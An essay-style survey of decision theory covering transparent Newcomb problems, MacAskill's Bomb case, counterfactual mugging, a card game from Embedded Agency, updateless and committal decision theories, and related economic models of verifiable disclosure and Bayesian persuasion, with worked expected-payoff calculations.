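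The eccentric's offer shows a drawback of judging theories by their results. In a world with many such eccentrics, a theory on which people should burn the note gets better results, so Greene would have to call burning it rational. Gauthier's critics can instead say that acquiring the disposition was rational but acting on it now is irrational. They then have to accept that a fully rational traveller who can't bind themselves will stay in the desert, and philosophers still disagree about whether that counts against the critics' view of rationality.

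## A predictor that checks one branch of the policy

Parfit's traveller reaches the front door already knowing what the driver predicted. The agent in Newcomb's problem is in the same position if both boxes are transparent. The agent sees $1,000 in the small box, sees whether the large box holds $1 million, and then takes either the large box alone or both. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* treats the two cases as having the same structure.

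A policy now has two branches, one for a full large box and one for an empty one, so there are four deterministic policies. Two of these are always taking one box and always taking both. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* names the other two. A "conformist" takes one box if the large box is full and both if it is empty, and a "rebel" does the reverse.

Under the usual rule, the predictor fills the box if it expects the agent to take one box. The predictor cannot forecast a rebel correctly, because a rebel takes both boxes if the box is full and one if it is empty. A conformist does the opposite, so either forecast comes true. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) excludes rebels and assumes that the predictor is too stingy to fill a conformist's box. MacDermott and colleagues instead have the predictor forecast what the agent would do after a particular observation. The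 forecast then depends on the agent's policy rather than its act, so every agent can play.

### Which sight the predictor checks

The predictor can ask about the full box, the empty box or both. This choice changes which policy is best, although Abram Demski, who mentions these variants in *Coherent Care*, thinks the differences don't matter much on most theories. Suppose the predictor follows its rule with probability 1 − e and does the opposite with probability e. At e = 0.01 the expected payoffs are as follows.

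| Agent's policy | Predictor fills the box if the agent would one-box on seeing it full | ... on seeing it empty | ... whatever it sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One box always | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One box only if full (conformist) | $990,010 | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| One box only if empty (rebel) | $10,010 | $990,990 | $10,010 |
| Both boxes always | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

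For any small e, the best policy and its expected payoff are:

- if the predictor checks the full sight, the conformist's, with 1,000,000(1 − e) + 1,000e;
- if it checks the empty sight, the rebel's, with 1,001,000(1 − e);
- if it checks both, one-boxing always, with 1,000,000(1 − e).

Always taking both boxes pays 1,000,000e + 1,000 under every rule. This policy is best only if the predictor's accuracy is below about 0.50025 in the first two versions, or below 0.5005 in the third. The threshold for Parfit's traveller is also about 0.50025.

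What the agent would do in the checked branch fixes the chance of a full box, so it can take the extra $1,000 in the unchecked branch without affecting that chance. This adds only $10 on average if the predictor checks what the agent would do on seeing a full box, because a conformist seldom sees an empty one. It adds $990 if the predictor checks what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, because a rebel nearly always sees a full one.

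So an updateless agent doesn't always take just one box. *Coherent Care* gets this wrong. Its predictor checks only what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, but its updateless agent leaves the small box even when the large one is empty, and so forgoes $1,000.

Even a small chance that the predictor checks the other branch can change which policy is best. At e = 0.01, if the predictor usually checks what the agent would do on seeing a full box, a conformist should switch to always one-boxing when the predictor checks the empty case more often than about once in 98,000 games. If the predictor usually checks the empty case, a rebel should switch to always one-boxing only when the predictor checks the full case more often than about once in 1,000 games. The rebel's threshold is higher because the rebel collects the extra $1,000 in nearly every game and would lose it by switching.

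A full box also tells the agent something about its own future. Arbital describes an agent that has until evening to choose and resolves to take one box only if the stock market ends the day higher. If the predictor can foresee that as well, a full box in the morning is a tip to buy shares. (The agent had better bet heavily. Its box will be empty on days when the market falls, which costs it about half a million dollars on average.)

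### Committing before the boxes come into view

Updateful agents, like the traveller who won't pay, take the extra $1,000 whatever they see. CDT and EDT agents both average $11,000 under all three rules.

Both agents would also welcome a commitment if it came early enough. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that in the full-sight version, an agent bound to take one box if it sees the million, and free to take both otherwise, averages $990,010. The CDT agent wants this commitment only while it can still affect the forecast. The EDT agent wants it until it sees the boxes, because having committed is evidence that the predictor has already made a favorable forecast. Meacham points out that if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, an EDT agent that can bind itself still tends to end up rich in Newcomb's problem, while a CDT agent doesn't.

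*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* describes one such commitment. Before seeing the boxes, the agent puts $1,001 in escrow and gets it back only if it takes one box. One-boxing is then better by a dollar. But an EDT agent sees the point of this only if it realises that without the escrow it will take both boxes, and that the predictor will have expected this. If it treats its later choice as still open, it notices that one-boxing without the escrow also goes with getting the million, so it won't pay even a small fee for the arrangement.

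### Bomb

Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* uses this structure to object to the theory. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left may contain a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to see which box it would take. She put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and nothing there if it took Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent sees a bomb in Left, next to a note saying she predicted it would take Right. There is nobody else in the universe, and no one will ever predict the agent again.

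CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An agent that follows functional decision theory, which is updateless, takes Left and burns.

This depends on how the story is read, because, as a commenter on MacAskill's critique noticed, it doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, the predictor didn't check the branch with the bomb. An updateless agent then takes Left when it is empty and pays the $100 when it isn't. There is a dispute only if the predictor showed its simulation a bomb.

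Let D be the agent's loss from burning to death, in dollars. An agent that would take Left even on seeing a bomb will see one with a chance of 10⁻²⁴ and otherwise pays nothing. An agent that would take Right on seeing a bomb will almost certainly see one. Their expected losses are

Left on seeing a bomb: D × 10⁻²⁴

Right on seeing a bomb: $100 × (1 − 10⁻²⁴), or very nearly $100.

The first policy is better unless D exceeds about $10²⁶. If D is $10 million, its expected cost is 10⁻¹⁷ dollars.

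With D at $10 million, an updateless agent takes Left only if the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 cases. At one error in 1,000, a policy of taking Left would cost $10,000 on average, so the agent would pay the $100, as other agents do. MacAskill's example therefore needs a nearly perfect predictor to get the agent to burn, and with such a predictor the agent would hardly ever burn.

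*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* argues that updateful agents can one-box, because the agent looking at the bomb may itself be the predictor's simulation. Taking one box inside the simulation causes the real agent to find a million. A CDT agent that cares about the real agent's money will therefore take one box if there is a fair chance that it is in the simulation.

The idea helps less in Bomb, because the agent has reason to take whichever box it already expects to take. An agent that expects to take Right should think it about equally likely that it is the simulation or the real agent, since the real agent will see a bomb too. Taking Left would then be about as likely to kill the real agent as to save it $100, so the agent takes Right. An agent that expects to take Left should be almost sure that it is the simulation, because the real agent will hardly ever see a bomb, so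 it takes Left. An agent that cares only about itself takes Right in any case, as the same commenter noted, because the simulation will end whatever it picks.

### Keeping to a policy after the forecast

MacAskill's complaint is that the agent burns for nothing. The predictor is dead, the forecast is on the note, and nobody will ever learn what the agent did. The argument for burning anyway runs roughly like this:

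1. Taking Left on seeing a bomb was the best policy beforehand.
2. An agent able to bind itself beforehand would have bound itself to that policy.
3. An agent that follows the policy without having bound itself has the same prospects as one that did.
4. So following the policy is rational, even in front of the bomb.

Most critics can accept the first three steps but reject the fourth. A CDT agent accepts the second only if it could have bound itself before the predictor ran her simulation.

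MacAskill rejects it on the basis of a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring should take the act with the highest payoff. MacAskill argues that a similar principle for near certainty would work just as well, in response to the objection that nobody is ever quite certain of such things. That seems right, since the agent in Bomb has no doubts that would make burning attractive, unless it suspects that it is a simulation.

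In a comment on the critique, Demski replies that taking Left is optimal by the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill's story includes an error rate, so it describes other ways things could have gone, and Demski thinks we may insist on judging the agent across all of them. On this view, the agent who burns is like a gambler who took a bet at very good odds and lost. But the agent in Bomb can still take Right, while the gambler has no choice left once the dice have landed.

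MacAskill also doubts that anyone should judge choices by earlier probabilities. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tried both and liked hummus more. Going by your earlier beliefs, you should order avocado, which is absurd. Demski answers this well by pointing out that the policy of ordering whichever sandwich you turn out to like was better even by your earlier beliefs, so an updateless agent orders hummus. Choosing a policy in advance still lets an agent use what it learns, and it leads to different choices than updating does only where somebody else's forecast depends on what the agent would do in circumstances it may never meet.

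Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes the complaint using a case with lower stakes. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at telling who will pay. An updateless agent refuses, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since the blackmail has already happened and can no longer be avoided. But Schwarz concedes that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

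Comparing results doesn't settle the disagreement, just as it didn't with Neal's categories. Two-boxers get $1,000 more among agents who see a full box, and also among those who see an empty one. Updateless agents do better only if the comparison also counts how often each kind of agent sees a full box. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for its whole lifetime would count this. Someone advising an agent already standing in front of the boxes has no obvious reason to count it.

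### What the agent would have bound itself to do

Some philosophers blame the agent's circumstances rather than its decision theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne took this view in 2004 of a puzzle in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one by one over two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking any one piece doesn't change whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so she should take it. She therefore takes them all and ends up with −9. If she had been able to bind herself to stop after the hundredth piece, she would have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

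Meacham draws a general rule from their discussion and calls it the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a decision theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. That would rule out many objections, including the objection that EDT agents end up poor in front of transparent boxes, because an EDT agent that could bind itself would do so before looking.

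The principle would also excuse EDT in a betting case from Arntzenius. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether you will win it. Whichever announcement you hear, the Red Sox bet then has the better payoff, by $1. So an EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of $7 over ten games, while a CDT agent bets on the Yankees and gains an average of $7. If the EDT agent could bind itself before the announcements, it would bet on the Yankees too. CDT has no such excuse in a Newcomb problem where the prediction was made before the agent existed, so the principle would shift the argument about who ends up rich in EDT's favor.

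Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind itself has extra options and so faces a different decision problem. Pointing out that the agent would do well in that problem is like pointing out that it would do well if it were omniscient. Meacham compares an older defence of CDT, which said that certain troubles vanish for agents who can randomize. That may be true, but it doesn't help an agent who has no way to randomize.

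A weaker claim does sound reasonable to Meacham: if no decision theory could avoid a bad result without binding, then no theory deserves blame for it. But that doesn't protect EDT or CDT, since another rule avoids these results with no binding at all. Under this rule, which Meacham calls committal decision theory, an agent acts as it would have bound itself to act. It scores each policy by

the sum, over all possible worlds, of (initial probability of the world, given the policy) × (initial utility of the world),

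and then does whatever the policy with the highest score requires in its present circumstances. The agent needn't have made any plan or promise, and it needs no special willpower. With a predictor that checks the full sight, the evidential form of this rule gives the conformist's policy $990,010 and selects it. In Bomb, it selects Left.

People asked Meacham why an agent should act on its initial beliefs when it now has better ones. Meacham answers that the question either assumes the standard theory or overlooks that the chosen policy already responds to current beliefs. The second part of this answer works when the choice is about sandwiches, but it offers little reassurance in Bomb, where the policy's response to the agent's knowledge of the bomb is to take the box containing it.

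Meacham admits that the rule has odd consequences of its own. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere at the local bar but expects that she would start drinking if she went. The rule scores policies as if the agent were sure to follow them, so the best policy is to go and not drink, and under the rule she should go.

The Binding Principle could still be defended by arguing that an ideally rational agent can bind itself, so an agent that can't is already less than ideally rational. Schwarz has some sympathy for this defence in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. If it is right, Eve's trouble comes from her own imperfect rationality. But then the standard theory gives good results only for ideal agents, and most people who want advice aren't ideal.

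### Executing a plan and making a decision

Suppose an ideal agent binds itself to take one box. Schwarz regards a bound agent as an automaton, so on this view the agent doesn't later decide to take one box. A rational agent may therefore end up one-boxing even though nobody can rationally decide to one-box.

This fits the escrow badly, though it fits an agent under hypnosis better. In the escrow case, an agent with $1,001 at stake does consult its goals, finds that one box now pays more, and decides to take it. The hard case is a person who has made no arrangement, considers the matter afresh and keeps to a resolution anyway. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can do this. Some hold that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. Others hold that it can be rational to follow a way of deliberating that serves the agent well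 overall, even against its present preferences. The first kind of argument is weak in Bomb, where the agent has about the best possible reason to reconsider. The second kind raises the dispute about step 4 again.

Schwarz also asks whether we should all commit now to one-boxing, in case we ever face a Newcomb problem, and answers with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. Here the demon checks a branch of your policy that belongs to a different problem. It predicts what you would do in Newcomb's problem and fills the opaque box only if you would take both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in the new game, so people committed to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem get $1,000 and the rest get $1,001,000.

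If both predictors are perfect, the commitment to one-box is worth making only when more than about 50.03% of the games you will face are ordinary Newcomb problems. A reader objected that real people often reward those they judge trustworthy and hardly ever play Revenge, which is surely true. An updateless agent can also take these frequencies into account, and it would plan to two-box in both games if it thought Revenge at least as likely as the original. So the case is a much bigger problem for people who praise one-boxers regardless of how likely each game is than for people who choose policies by those likelihoods.

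### Updatelessness as a theory of commitment

A recent proposal would let both sides keep most of what they want. Much of the work on updateless choice appeared on the web forum LessWrong, and Schmied's essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the forum's writers were doing "commitment theory" rather than decision theory. Commitment theory is about what we should bind our future selves to do, whereas decision theory is about which choices are rational. Its central idea is a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment refuses to pay blackmailers, pays the driver, and takes Left in Bomb, but need not believe that burning is the rational choice.

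In another exchange, Schmied describes commitment theory as basically a different framing of updatelessness. A drawback of this framing is that a CDT agent that makes the great commitment, like the one that rewrites its decision rule at noon, has no reason to extend the commitment to predictors that examined the agent earlier. Updateless choice in its usual form isn't limited by when the predictor examined the agent.

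People may also be unable to make such a commitment. One reader of the essay doubted that it could come about just from reading the words. Another rewrote the scene in Bomb so that the committed agent looks at the bomb, concludes that its commitment must have been weaker than it believed, and takes Right. This is better reasoning than it may seem. Suppose the agent starts out thinking there is only one chance in a million that it would take Right on seeing a bomb. The odds that it will take Right, once it has seen one, are

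10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²⁴, or 10¹⁸ to 1.

An agent that means to take Left must therefore regard itself as almost certain to fail, until it succeeds.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, objected to giving up the word "rational". Dai argued that if we say people should force their future selves to be irrational, we stop looking for a better account on which they should always do what is rational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two facets, one for choices and one for commitments, and that the new framing was mainly meant to start a conversation. Schmied doesn't think the framing works in the end. Dai's worry seems fair, because an agent looking at the bomb can take only one box, and being told that Right is rational in one respect and Left in another doesn't help it choose.

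### Every point at which the problem consults the agent

MacAskill gives a two-part answer, much like that of Gauthier's critics. We can use CDT to judge characters as well as acts, and it may then recommend being a cooperative person but defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues that this compromise rests on too narrow an idea of a decision problem.

Philosophers often describe a problem by giving an agent's beliefs and options at one moment, which Demski calls a decision-point. Transparent Newcomb and Bomb don't fit that description, because the predictor checks what the agent would do on seeing something it may never see. Demski prefers to define a decision problem as a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a world. The function may run the procedure several times, sometimes on hypothetical situations. We then judge the procedure by how well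 it does on average over all the worlds the function can return.

A test of this kind is fair only if the agent's beliefs match what actually happens when it faces the problem. Demski thinks the smoking lesion fails this condition for CDT, because an agent that knows CDT agents smoke can't believe that the statistics linking smoking with the lesion apply to itself. Transparent Newcomb passes, because any agent can be run through it mechanically. Each time the agent is consulted, its beliefs need only match the true chances given what it observes. Under this condition, both sides are now answering the same question, and the conformist's $990,010 beats the two-boxer's $11,000.

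One objection draws on David Lewis's view that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational and don't know how they choose. Such people's beliefs may not match the facts. Demski answers that nobody designs flaws into an agent on purpose, but accepts that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances.

Demski also describes, and partly likes, a stricter condition under which the predictor may not truly fool the agent it imagines. An agent that sees what looks like a full box must assign the right probability to being imaginary. Updateful agents can then often find the best act by ordinary reasoning, as the CDT agent did when it suspected it was in a simulation. Demski leans towards the looser condition because it seems to cover more problems, but isn't sure that it does. The looser condition also has a drawback, since the problem doesn't supply a prior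 and an updateless agent has to use its own.

MacAskill could refuse to average over runs of the problem, because the person in front of the bomb wants to know what to do now and doesn't care how the same procedure fares in other runs. Demski responds in the last argument that an agent is a collection of decisions that serve a common purpose, much as a shark's skin and heart both serve the shark. Good advice to an agent therefore shouldn't set its decisions against each other. One test for such conflict is whether another policy would be at least as good from every decision point and better from at least one.

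Applied to Bomb, that test doesn't rule out taking Right. The agent that sees a real bomb prefers Right, so switching to Left can't be an improvement from where it stands. Demski allows for this. If the agent cares only about how things go in the actual world, its decision-points may want different things, and updateful choice can then be correct for it. (Demski would let such an agent refuse the deal in counterfactual mugging, a case in which a predictor asks for money because of how a coin fell.)

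Two commenters on MacAskill's critique reached much the same conclusion. One described a person who is selfish in the ordinary way and cares about what happens to "me", meaning whoever is now looking at the bomb. The other pointed out that even this person, before opening their eyes, would want to bind themselves to take Left. The first agreed but replied that the person had not actually bound themselves and that, given what they care about, it is now rational to take Right, and the second accepted this reply.

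## A predictor that knows the policy but not what the agent has seen

When a predictor knows an agent's whole policy but not what the agent has observed, each act affects the forecast only as one part of that policy. The effect may be small, as an invented example shows.

### Ten thousand tickets

Before playing Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes, an agent draws one of 10,000 equally likely numbered tickets and reads the number. The predictor knows how likely the agent is to one-box at each ticket, but not which ticket it drew. It fills the opaque box with a chance equal to the average of those 10,000 probabilities. If the average is m, the agent's expected payoff before the draw is

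1,000,000 m + 1,000 (1 − m) = 1,000 + 999,000 m.

Switching any single ticket from two boxes to one raises m by 0.0001 and the expected payoff by $99.90. The ex ante optimal policy is therefore to one-box at every ticket, which pays $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for taking both boxes at every ticket.

Suppose the agent has drawn ticket 17 and chooses updatefully. A CDT agent takes both boxes, as it always does once the predictor has made its forecast. Another agent might accept that its act at ticket 17 goes with a higher m, but treat that act as no evidence about what it would do at any other ticket. For this agent, one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by 0.0001, which is worth $100, but gives up $1,000, so it takes both boxes too. It would reason the same way at every other ticket, so it ends up with $1,000.

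Before the draw, one-boxing at ticket 17 had an expected cost of 10 cents, because the agent would give up the $1,000 only if it drew that ticket. After the draw the cost is a certain $1,000, but the benefit is still $100. An agent that reasons this way one-boxes at a ticket only if the chance of drawing it was above 0.001. With 500 equally likely tickets it one-boxes at all of them, and with 10,000 it one-boxes at none. It is like one of 10,000 people who can each pay $1,000 to give everybody $100.

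The result changes if the agent takes its acts at different tickets to be correlated. Suppose that one-boxing at ticket 17, compared with two-boxing there, raises its probability of one-boxing at each other ticket by k. If w is the chance of drawing ticket 17, then one-boxing raises the agent's estimate of m by

w + (1 − w) k.

With w at 0.0001, this exceeds 0.001 when k is above about 0.0009. At k = 0.01, one-boxing is worth about $10,100, ten times what it costs. An agent that would think about ticket 4,203 just as it thinks about ticket 17 should set k close to 1, so an updateful agent goes wrong here only if it regards its acts on different tickets as almost perfectly independent. Such independence would be more plausible if each ticket had a different argument about Newcomb's problem printed on it.

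Even so, the holder of ticket 17 would do best if the policy were to one-box on every ticket except 17. That holder would then expect $1,000,900, and the holder of any other ticket would expect $999,900. If the agent could rewrite its policy after the draw and before the predictor read it, it would add an exception for the ticket it held. The predictor would then read an average one-boxing probability of 0.9999, although the agent was certain to take both boxes. To avoid this, the predictor must read the rule the agent had before the draw, including any tendency to rewrite it.

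### The card game

The card game from Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* has only two observations, but an updateful agent does badly in it whatever it believes about correlation. As before, Alice loses x² dollars, where x is Bob's probability that her card is High. Bob knows her policy but sees the card only if she shows it.

Suppose Alice never shows a High card and shows a Low one with chance r. Half of all games have a High card, which she hides, and another (1 − r)/2 have a Low card that she hides. So Bob sees no card in (2 − r)/2 of all games, and when he sees none his probability that the card is High is

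x = (1/2) / ((2 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r).

Alice loses nothing when she shows a Low card. Her expected loss is therefore

(2 − r)/2 × 1/(2 − r)² = 1/(2(2 − r)).

This is 25 cents if she never shows a Low card, 33 cents if she shows half of them, and 50 cents if she shows them all.

Bob's estimates average one half under any policy, because half the cards are High and he estimates honestly. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, so Alice's expected loss is always 1/4 plus the variance of Bob's estimate. Anything she lets him learn increases that variance and therefore her expected loss.

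That is a good reason for Alice to plan to hide every card, but it is less persuasive once she sees that her card is Low. Showing it saves her 25 cents if Bob expects her to hide Low cards and a dollar if he expects her to show them. She gains either way, and CDT and EDT agents both show the card.

Correlation can't help because only the Alice who drew a High card gains from secrecy, by losing 25 cents instead of a dollar. *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls a case "all-upside" if choosing by policy leaves the agent better off in the situation it is in, as it does for every ticket holder. In "mixed-upside" cases, the benefit goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist. If Alice hides a Low card, she loses 25 cents, but the same policy would have saved her 75 cents if she had drawn a High one. At even odds, that policy is an excellent bet before the draw.

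If the chance of a High card is h, Alice loses h² on average by never showing a card and h by always showing Low ones, so secrecy saves her h(1 − h). When 99 cards in every hundred are High, this is about a cent per game, but Alice must give up 98 cents whenever she draws a Low card and keeps it secret.

It also depends on how well Bob reads her. Suppose he identifies her policy correctly with chance R and treats his reading as certain. If she hides Low cards, she loses 25 cents when he is right and a dollar when he is wrong. If she shows them, she loses money only on High cards, a dollar when he is right and 25 cents when he is wrong. Hiding is then the better policy only if

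R/4 + (1 − R) < (R + (1 − R)/4)/2,

which requires R to be above 7/9, or about 0.78. A Bob who reads people only slightly better than chance would be good enough for Newcomb's problem, where the threshold is 0.5005, but Alice shouldn't keep secrets from him.

### Counterfactual mugging

The card game is a variant of an older puzzle with larger sums. Nesov, in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines that Omega, a predictor known to be honest, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

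0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Yet the agent first hears of the deal after the coin has landed, when paying can only lose it $100.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay. Omega will never return, so the agent can't expect future rewards for paying. The coin also lands tails in nearly every branch of a many-worlds universe, so paying doesn't secure $10,000 for a double in a parallel world. An agent that heard of the deal in time could contract with a third party to lose $1,000 if it refused to pay, but this agent has no such contract.

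If Omega predicts correctly with probability R, paying is the better policy when 2R − 1 exceeds 0.01, which means R must be above 0.505. Unlike Bob, Omega knows what the agent has seen. The same conflict arises because the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails, whereas in Bob's case it arises because he doesn't know which card Alice has.

One of Nesov's readers used an analogy to make Omega's request sound more ordinary. Only two tickets remain in a lottery, at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so a neighbour buys one on your behalf, and it loses. Most people would feel they owed the neighbour $100. Other readers objected that you will have to deal with a neighbour again, and that nothing in the story makes the neighbour's handing over a win depend on your willingness to cover a loss. Both objections are fair, so the analogy does little to make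 Omega's request seem less odd.

In a symmetrical version, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays gets $9,900 for certain, and one that always refuses gets nothing. As with the tickets, an updateful agent will pay if it thinks that paying on heads makes it more than one percentage point more likely to pay on tails. In the original puzzle, no correlation can bring it any money once the coin has come up tails. An agent can therefore consistently pay in the symmetrical version and refuse in the original, although some people have concluded from the symmetrical version that an agent should choose whole policies and so pay in both.

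### Did the predictor invent the loss?

Omega's offer is arbitrary, and another of Nesov's readers exploited this by inventing No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. If such predictors are as likely as each other, a policy of paying loses money. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with chance p and otherwise meets Omega before the toss. Paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so the agent should plan to pay only if p is below about 0.33. (A reader who did this sum got 9/29, or 0.31, by mistakenly counting the payment as $1,000.)

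Defenders of paying reply that the agent has met Omega and has no evidence of No-mega. They can't rely heavily on this, because an updateless agent chooses its policy using the probabilities it had before it met anyone. Whether it should pay depends on those probabilities, which may well have made Omega much more likely than No-mega.

Garrabrant, who devised the card game, likes it because it takes this power away from the predictor. Bob doesn't reward or punish anyone. He loses money on his own estimates, x² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − x)² if it is High. If he really thinks the card is High with probability b, his expected loss is

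b(1 − x)² + (1 − b)x²,

which is smallest when x = b. So he gives his honest estimate for his own sake, and Alice loses a dollar on a hidden High card only because her habit of showing Low ones has told him what it is.

A version of Bob that played No-mega's role would have to act against his own interests. To favour people who show Low cards, he would have to give a low estimate when they hide a card, even though he knew the card was High, and this would increase his own loss. Someone still had to choose x² as Alice's loss, and with a different loss she may want Bob to know more. But she can look up the rule for her losses, whereas she can only guess which eccentric predictors exist.

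The odds in the card game are also clear, since they come from the deck. This matters because the value of a mixed-upside policy depends on the prior used to judge it. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a reader imagines that Omega would give the agent $100 if the second prime number were 4, provided that the agent would pay $1 if it weren't. This offer is attractive only if the agent chooses as though it didn't yet know that the second prime is 3. The essay's author sees no clear line between ignoring too much knowledge and ignoring too little, and wouldn't pay even $10 to gain $1 million in a world that was extremely unlikely from the start.

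### How secrets unravel

Economists studied problems like Alice's before anyone wrote about Omega. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) examines whether a seller who knows a product's quality can profit by keeping quiet. The seller can say as little as it likes but can't lie, because buyers can check its statements afterwards. Suppose a box can hold up to 100 apples and the seller promises at least six. A seller with seven apples would have promised at least seven and charged more, so buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six. If the seller promises nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller states the true number.

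If Alice gains by showing a Low card, she can end up with a reason to show other cards too. Add a third card, Middle, to the deck, and let Bob estimate the card's value, with Low worth 0, Middle 1/2 and High 1. If Alice hides every card, Bob's estimate is 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. With a Low card, she would rather show it. Once Bob expects that, his estimate for a hidden card rises to 3/4, so with a Middle card she can cut her loss from 56 cents to 25 by showing it as well. Bob then knows that any hidden card is High. Her average loss rises from 25 cents when she hides every card to 37.5 cents when she shows only Low, and to about 42 cents when she shows both Low and Middle.

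In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves that a salesman who may conceal data but not misreport it ends up concealing nothing that matters to a rational buyer. The salesman can always reveal everything, so his report must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would. A rational buyer's estimates must also equal the true quality on average. Since they are never too low, they can be right on average only if they are never too high.

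The proof assumes that the buyer can't decide in advance to ignore reports. Without that assumption there is another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores the reports and the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom rules it out as unnatural, because a buyer who receives precise information has good reason to use it. If Bob could commit to never looking at a card, he would save Alice from her own temptation but do worse himself, since he loses 25 cents in every game when he doesn't know the card and nothing when he does.

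Milgrom also assumes that buyers know when the salesman is holding something back. Suppose instead that, with probability d, an accident prevents Alice from showing her card, and Bob can't tell whether one has happened. She shows every Low card she can, so r is 1 − d and her expected loss is 1/(2(1 + d)). If accidents happen half the time, she loses 33 cents on average instead of 50, because she is as tempted to show a Low card as before but can do it less often.

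In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To (2005) describe another exception, which can arise when the audience already has some private information about the senders. Among senders with good news, the weakest are then the most eager to announce it, so announcing it can look bad and better senders may keep quiet. They test this by looking at which academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in their voicemail greetings.

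In these models, the audience works out what a self-interested sender would do after seeing its information. Alice with a Low card and Alice with a High card are in effect separate players, and neither will accept a loss to help the other. Economists call this a lack of commitment, and it amounts to updateful choice. Bob's ability to read policies doesn't help Alice if she chooses this way, because he correctly predicts that she will show a Low card.

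### Committing to an information policy

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender who publicly commits to a way of gathering information and must report whatever it finds. In their main example, the sender is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict only the guilty 30% after a perfect one.

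The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, correctly puts each implicated defendant's chance of guilt at exactly one half, and convicts all 60, twice the number who are guilty.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the sender should reveal nothing if her payoff is a concave function of the audience's belief, and everything if it is convex. Concave means that the payoff from an intermediate belief is better than an average of the payoffs from extreme ones. Alice's payoff is −x², which is concave, so she should hide every card. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating can give a sender more than commitment does, so Alice can't get her average loss below 25 cents.

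Commitment isn't always necessary. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) consider a sender who knows the facts, can't lie, and hasn't committed to anything, and an audience with a finite number of possible responses. They show that this sender can do as well as a committed one exactly when, under some optimal policy, the audience's response is definite in each state of the world and the sender never prefers to reveal the whole truth.

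Apples can illustrate this too. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any weight of apples from 0 to 100 pounds, the price is fixed, and buyers want a box only if they expect at least 60 pounds. Every seller with 20 pounds or more can promise "at least 20". Those boxes hold 60 pounds on average, so buyers take them, and 80% of all boxes sell, compared with 40% if buyers knew every weight. A seller with 90 pounds has no reason to say so, because the box sells anyway at the same price. In Grossman's case, sellers reveal their weights because buyers pay a little more for each extra apple.

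Alice's best policy fails the second condition, because when she has a Low card she would rather reveal it. She therefore needs either a commitment, such as the dollar she might leave with a friend, or an updateless way of choosing. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he can name any probability, but it would if he had to round to the nearest percent.

She could also leave her card face down. If Bob can see that she hasn't looked, even an updateful Alice will hide the card, because showing it without looking would cost her 50 cents on average and hiding it costs 25. She should be willing to pay up to 25 cents not to look. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender who may conceal results does as well as one who must report them, provided that the choice of investigation is public and the audience can verify whatever the sender reports.

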